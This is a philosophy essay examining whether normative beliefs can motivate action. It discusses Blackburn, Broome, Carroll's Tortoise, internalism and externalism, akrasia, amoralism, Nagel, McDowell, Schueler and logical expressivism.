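Blackburn also objects that O(p → q) misrepresents conditional advice. He begins with a paradox in the logic of "ought". If you kill someone, you ought to kill him gently. Suppose you do kill someone. It seems to follow that you ought to kill him gently, and therefore, since a gentle killing is a killing, that you ought to kill him. Reading the conditional as O(p → q) blocks this inference, because you can comply by killing nobody.

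But Blackburn imagines a race between Galloper, Trotter and Canter. He advises a bookmaker friend to offer even odds on Trotter if Galloper doesn't run, since Canter is better than Trotter. On the reading in question, this advice means that it ought to be the case that either Galloper runs or the friend offers those odds. Galloper's running would satisfy this, but it wouldn't count as following the advice.

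Blackburn also imagines officials discussing a policy of locking up Iraqis at random. One says that if they do it, they should humiliate the prisoners, and another says that if they do it, they should treat them decently. George agrees with both, which bewilders the others. But O(p → q) and O(p → not-q) together imply only O(not-p), so George would be making the sensible point that they should not lock anyone up. Blackburn thinks people who give such advice take the end as settled and recommend a plan for it. The conclusion "kill gently" follows only on the supposition that there will be a killing, and it may count against that supposition, because if none of the soldiers knows how to kill gently, perhaps they should not kill anyone.

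The examples are convincing about advice but weaker against Broome, who need not hold that every "if" followed by an "ought" expresses a requirement on attitudes. Blackburn and Broome are also closer than their dispute suggests. Iago intends to destroy Othello and lies about Desdemona to do it. Blackburn condemns both the end and the means and grudgingly admits that Iago plans well, but he sees no use in asking whether the plan gives Iago a "normative reason" to lie. Broome's formula lets one fault an Iago who plots and never acts, without implying that the actual Iago ought to lie.

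### From one intention to another

The corkscrew example comes closer than the requirement itself to showing reason influencing the will. The man reasons his way to a new intention without any premise about what he ought to do. Hume officially confined reason to discovering truth and falsehood, so this goes beyond what he allowed.

Broome later gave up the view that such reasoning is correct whenever the contents of the premises entail the content of the conclusion. In a 2015 reply to critics, he gives the example of someone who intends to visit Venice and believes that people there will pester her to buy handbags. It follows from what she intends and believes that they will pester her, but she can't correctly reason her way to *intending* to be pestered. So he now thinks correctness also depends on which attitudes are involved and how rationality allows us to base one on another.

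Whatever the details of his reasoning, the man with the corkscrew already intended to open the wine. An intention is a desire in the broad sense, so the extra element that Blackburn says deliberation needs was present from the start, and the reasoning transferred it from the end to the means. To refute Blackburn, a Kantian needs someone who reasons from beliefs alone to an intention, as the Tortoise would if it went from "I ought to go to the shed" to getting up. Broome's enkrasia requires the Tortoise to have the intention if it keeps the belief, but a requirement can hold even if no one can meet it by reasoning. Nicholas Shackel complains in *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* that Broome's 1999 account leaves out how rationality guides action. The complaint seems fair here, since the Tortoise could satisfy the requirement equally well by giving up its belief about the shed.

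Even if the tortoise did form the intention, it might not have done so by reasoning. Broome points out that a person can come to intend the means to her end through a process that happens in her but that she does not carry out, and that she can be more rational afterwards.

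## Cognitivist replies and whether moral judgement must motivate

If a belief about what it ought to do could get the Tortoise off the lawn, Blackburn would lose more than a point about practical reason. The best-known argument for expressivism also depends on the claim that beliefs cannot move people by themselves. Eggers (2015), in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, reports that philosophers widely regard it as the most powerful argument for non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are not beliefs, and that they generally trace it to Hume. It combines internalism with the Humean theory, and in its strict form it runs:

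1. Moral judgements motivate people by themselves.
2. Beliefs never motivate anyone by themselves.
3. So moral judgements are not beliefs.

It matters whether moral judgements motivate by themselves, because a belief can motivate when combined with a desire. The belief that the kettle has boiled gets a man out of his chair if he wants tea. If the judgement that he ought to visit his aunt likewise moved him only because he also wanted to do what he ought, it could be a belief too.

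Internalism in its usual form is slightly weaker than the first premise, because it leaves open where the motivation comes from. This allows Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem*, to accept cognitivism, internalism and the Humean theory together. He thinks that to judge that one ought to do something is to believe that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. Someone who believes this and doesn't want to do it is incoherent by her own standards. A rational person will therefore have the desire as well as the belief, although they are separate states. Smith still has to explain what makes the desire match the belief, and he appeals to a tendency towards coherence that he takes to be part of being rational.

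### The trouble with "I ought"

Achilles's first two notebook entries are plain facts about the frost and the shed, and a Humean would expect the Tortoise to be indifferent to them. That indifference is compatible with internalism, which concerns normative judgements. But it doesn't establish the second premise either, because a cognitivist can agree that beliefs about the weather don't move someone who has no desires, but hold that beliefs about what one ought to do are different. Blackburn can rule this out only if the Tortoise accepts entry (4), "You ought to go to the shed", and still stays where it is.

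However, if the Tortoise sincerely accepts (4) and feels no inclination to go, it is a counterexample to internalism, at least about judgements of this kind. If nobody can accept "I ought to go" without some inclination to go, then the Tortoise has not accepted it, whatever it told Achilles, and the story shows nothing about people who have. Either way, the example cannot support both premises of the argument.

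In *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, Suikkanen sorts theories by whether they make motivation part of a normative judgement. A Tortoise that judges it ought to go but is completely unmoved is impossible on theories that do, and merely odd on theories that never do.

Expressivists normally make motivation part of the judgement, so their natural answer is that the Tortoise has accepted a sentence without making the judgement. R. M. Hare noted in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that people sometimes say "I ought" in inverted commas, meaning only that others would say they ought. For Allan Gibbard, in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), concluding that one ought to go is roughly planning to go, and the Tortoise has no such plan. This explains quite well why writing (4) in the notebook is useless, since Achilles can write down the words but cannot give the Tortoise the attitude. But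 a cognitivist can equally say that the Tortoise has repeated the words without forming the belief, so the story gives no reason to think the judgement is an attitude rather than a belief.

Blackburn doesn't rely entirely on that answer. In *Ruling Passions* he allows that someone may judge an act right and feel no motivation to do it, or may even be drawn to what he judges evil, as Milton's Satan is. He grants externalists these individual cases, but thinks they make sense only against a background of people in whom judgement and motivation go together. If nobody in a community ever felt any reluctance to do what they called "wrong", we would doubt that the word meant *wrong*.

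With the link this loose, the Tortoise can sincerely accept (4) on one unusual evening without being moved. But cognitivists can have a loose link too. If most people want to do what they ought, their beliefs about what they ought to do will normally move them. Eggers argues that non-cognitivists need only the weak premise that moral judgements *potentially* motivate. One unmoved Tortoise doesn't refute this. However, non-cognitivists who use this premise must still show that moral judgement sometimes motivates without help from a separate desire, and the fact that it usually motivates people doesn't show that.

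Externalists say the Tortoise has a true belief that it ought to go but doesn't care about doing what it ought. So an externalist can accept everything Blackburn claims about the brute extra and remain a cognitivist. This seems to me the most damaging point for anyone who hopes to argue from the Tortoise to expressivism, because the externalist needs no special account of what the Tortoise is thinking.

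Smith objects that externalism misdescribes how good people respond when they change their moral judgements. Suppose a woman has always meant to vote for one party, and a friend convinces her that she ought to vote for the other. If she is a good person, what she wants to do will change along with her judgement. The externalist can explain this by a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith thinks this makes her a kind of moral fetishist, since good people care directly about honesty or their children's welfare, and not only about rightness. But people can have both sorts of concern, and it isn't fetishistic for a father who is sick of his children at three in the morning to get up because he thinks he ought to.

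### The akratic and the amoralist

Most akratics differ considerably from the Tortoise. Someone who thinks she ought to ring her mother but watches television all evening usually feels some motivation to ring, so she is not a counterexample to internalism.

Donald Davidson's 1970 essay "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" explains how she can act against her own judgement. She judges that, in the light of everything she has considered, it would be better to ring, which is a judgement about what her reasons support. But she acts on a further, outright judgement in favour of the television. The Tortoise may similarly have judged what its reasons support without judging outright that it is better to go. Davidson later identified such outright judgements with intentions, and if he was right, Achilles could never obtain one by adding to the notebook. But it is then doubtful that the outright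 judgement is a belief.

In harder cases, motivation disappears altogether. A severely depressed man might know that he ought to answer his sister's letters and feel nothing about it. Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, describes the resulting objection to unconditional internalism, that practical irrationality might completely defeat someone's moral motivation while leaving her appreciation of her moral reasons intact.

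Many internalists respond by restricting their claim to rational agents. They can then call both the depressed man and the Tortoise irrational. But if "irrational" just means that a person's judgements fail to move him, the restricted claim is trivial and an externalist can accept it. Smith avoids this by giving an independent explanation of why such a person is incoherent, so restricted internalism depends on whether his explanation, or another independent one, succeeds.

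A different problem comes from the amoralist, whom the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but is utterly indifferent to them. An example would be a fraudster who can explain why it is wrong to rob pensioners but keeps robbing them without regret. David Brink defended the possibility of such people in 1989 as part of a case for externalism. Bromwich (2016), in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, argues that amoralism gives internalists no reason to abandon or even modify their view.

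Internalists who deny that the fraudster really makes moral judgements can point out that people often judge what someone thinks by what she is inclined to do. But if that were the only test, no possible case could count against internalism. The fraudster may distinguish murder from manslaughter as carefully as anyone, see what is unfair in an unfamiliar case, and change her verdict when she learns a new fact. Given such evidence, it would be strange to insist that she has no moral opinions, though an internalist could still say that she has only learned to predict other people's.

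Even a convincing amoralist would not show that the Tortoise is possible. The fraudster ignores morality but looks after herself, and she may believe she has no good reason to be moral. The Tortoise, however, accepts that going to the shed is best for it and that staying is irrational. One could reject internalism about moral judgements because of the fraudster and still think that nobody can believe she has most reason to do something without being at all moved to do it.

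Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, suspects that both sides wrongly assume that moral judgements are all of one kind and all relate to motivation in the same way. His example is students who read Peter Singer's 1972 essay arguing that people in rich countries ought to give much more to those in need. A student might agree with Singer but feel no urge to give anything, and yet find it almost impossible to steal from her flatmate. If her judgements about giving and stealing do relate to motivation differently, the Tortoise's reaction to one "ought" is little evidence about the others.

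### Beliefs that move people

A cognitivist who wants to keep internalism can instead reject the Humean theory. Proctor (2010) does this in *How moral knowledge motivates*. He argues that moral truths are truths about reasons for action, and that people who respond properly to those reasons are motivated to act. He admits that his version of internalism is much harder to establish than most internalists have supposed, and that it would be incompatible with cognitivism if the Humean theory were true.

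Thomas Nagel thinks motivation need not begin with a desire, and his reason is clearest in the case of prudence. Suppose a woman isn't hungry tonight but buys bread because she will be hungry tomorrow, when the shops are shut. A Humean will credit her with a present desire that her future wants be satisfied. Nagel agrees that she has this desire, but he thinks we attribute it to her *because* the prospect of tomorrow's hunger moves her, so the desire cannot explain why the prospect moves her. He calls such desires "motivated", unlike hunger, which simply comes to us. He also thinks that if reasons always depended on present desires, someone could have good reason tonight to throw away bread she knew she would want in the morning.

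Nagel would say that the imprudent Tortoise does not think of the animal that will freeze tonight as fully real and fully itself. This is a better diagnosis than simply calling the Tortoise irrational, because it identifies something that might be missing from its thinking. A Humean can reply that concern for one's own future is a desire so common that nobody notices it until it is absent. I don't see how the Tortoise's case could help decide between these two views.

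John McDowell's "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978) gives more weight to how people see a situation. For example, two guests at a party might notice a young man standing alone. One sees that he is shy and needs someone to talk to, and she goes over. McDowell thinks that seeing his situation this way is enough to move her. We can also say that she wants to help him, but on his view this adds no separate element to the explanation. The guest who doesn't go over does not see the situation quite as she does, even if he would agree with every sentence she used to describe it. McDowell treats weakness of will similarly, as a case in which a competing desire clouds the person's view.

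For McDowell, then, the Tortoise only seems to accept what a virtuous tortoise would accept. Blackburn objects in *Ruling Passions* that we often need to separate what people notice from how they react. If a man finds a female colleague "cute" and treats her accordingly, we want to say that he notices the same features as everyone else but reacts to them in an objectionable way. McDowell can fairly answer that the man sees her wrongly, but then it is difficult to say what the man and his better-behaved colleagues have in common when they look at her.

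Evidence from the brain may not resolve the matter either. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, notes that many anti-Humeans already accept that a desire precedes every normal action, so research showing this would not be enough. It would also have to show that the desire must precede the normative belief.

### Mrs. Ganderhoot in the rain

G. F. Schueler's contribution to the 1995 centenary issue suggests a more general reply. In his example, old Mrs. Ganderhoot lists the facts that favour helping her across the street, and the narrator accepts them all. She then gets him to agree that he morally ought to help her, other things being equal, then that morality requires it, and finally that he ought to help her all things considered. She writes down her successes, but he still crosses the street without her.

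Schueler thinks the "ought" judgements add nothing to her case. They are true because of the facts she listed at the start, and they mean only that those facts give him reason to help. If "you ought to help" were a further reason, on top of the facts that make it true, a complete list of his reasons would have to include it. The longer list would then support a new "ought", which would be another reason to add to the list, and so on forever.

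This seems right when the person knows the underlying facts. If a doctor tells a patient that he ought to stop taking some tablets without explaining why, her "ought" gives him new grounds for stopping, but only because it is evidence of facts he doesn't know. Schueler also doesn't deny that an "ought" may have some persuasive effect, since people sometimes overlook what their own reasons support. His regress is about how strong an argument is, whereas Blackburn's is about what gets an agent to act.

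Schueler also claims that "ought" is no more puzzling when applied to actions than to beliefs. If your car's engine is making a worrying noise, you ought to doubt that the car will reach town. A coach expects to lose most of the season's games because the schedule is hard and several of the best players are injured. Nobody finds it mysterious that judgements about what we ought to believe can be true, or that people often believe what they ought to. Schueler concludes that whatever explains this will explain the case of action too.

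If a true "ought" about belief can leave someone unmoved, then the fact that a moral "ought" about action can do so is no evidence that it isn't true. But the comparison does not show that reason moves us to act. Engel, whose *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* ("Can logic move the mind?") sides with the Tortoise about both belief and action, would say that Schueler has extended the regress rather than stopped it. Engel still thinks modus ponens governs how people should reason, whether or not it can move them.

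A difference between the two cases also helps Blackburn. We generally expect two competent people with the same evidence about the team to reach similar beliefs about its chances. But if they know the same facts about an empty Saturday, one may go fishing and the other may stay in bed without either making a mistake. Whatever takes people from facts to actions varies between them in a way that the ability to draw conclusions does not, and desire is the obvious candidate. This is good evidence that desire plays that role in choices about a free Saturday, but weaker evidence that it does in the case of Mrs. Ganderhoot, because most of us think the man who ran has gone wrong somewhere.

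Azevedo (2007), in *Razões para agir* ("Reasons for action"), adapts her story and argues that moral norms primarily serve as rules of inference that take a person from facts to action. On this view, the old claim that one cannot derive norms from facts is a misunderstanding, because it treats norms as premises. This is an appealing way to complete Schueler's comparison. But a person who has the rule "help people who are stuck" is presumably disposed to help them, and Blackburn would call that disposition a desire.

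### Expressivism about logic

If the regress supports expressivism about ethics, it might also support expressivism about logic. Besson examines such an argument in her 2019 paper. Logical expressivists hold that knowing modus ponens is a favourable attitude towards drawing certain types of conclusion from certain types of premise, rather than knowledge of a truth. Their argument parallels the moral one. Someone who knows modus ponens must be ready to infer in accordance with it, and Carroll's Tortoise shows that knowing a further truth cannot make someone ready to do this, so knowing modus ponens cannot be knowing a truth. Hartry Field and Crispin Wright have defended non-cognitivist views of logic, so not everyone would find this conclusion absurd.

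Besson rejects the argument and defends cognitivism about logic. She points out that cognitivists in ethics have long disputed the claim that beliefs are inert, and that some philosophers of mind connect belief with action in their accounts of belief. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson treat knowing how to do something as a special way of knowing a truth.

She also compares the roles that moral and logical principles play when people explain themselves. A vegetarian who refuses the stew may say that it's wrong to eat meat. Even if she says instead that she was brought up vegetarian, the moral judgement can still be among her ultimate reasons. Schueler's coach, by contrast, would talk about the schedule and the injuries, and it would be very strange for him to mention modus ponens. This difference fits Besson's view that knowledge of logical principles plays an enabling role. If modus ponens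 does not motivate the coach, an argument about what motivates people gives no reason to deny that he knows it as a truth.

The attitude may not stop the regress anyway. A Tortoise could wholeheartedly favour modus ponens and still fail to infer Z, just as someone can favour regular exercise and never exercise. If the logical expressivist replies that a Tortoise with the right attitude would by definition infer Z, the cognitivist can define knowledge of modus ponens in the same way.

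Besson had finished a book on the regress by June 2021, according to the notes to her recorded talk *Corine Besson on Knowing How to Reason Logically*, but Oxford University Press does not seem to have published it yet. In an October 2025 talk, *Rule-Following, Particularism and The Particular-First View of Deductive Reasoning*, she proposed an alternative to the standard view that anyone who reasons deductively follows a general rule. If she is right, the usual diagnosis of Carroll's dialogue, that Achilles has written down a rule as though it were a premise, may be correct about Achilles without explaining how ordinary people reach Z. Logical expressivists would also have a problem, because a favourable attitude towards a general type of inference would no longer obviously explain why someone draws a particular conclusion.
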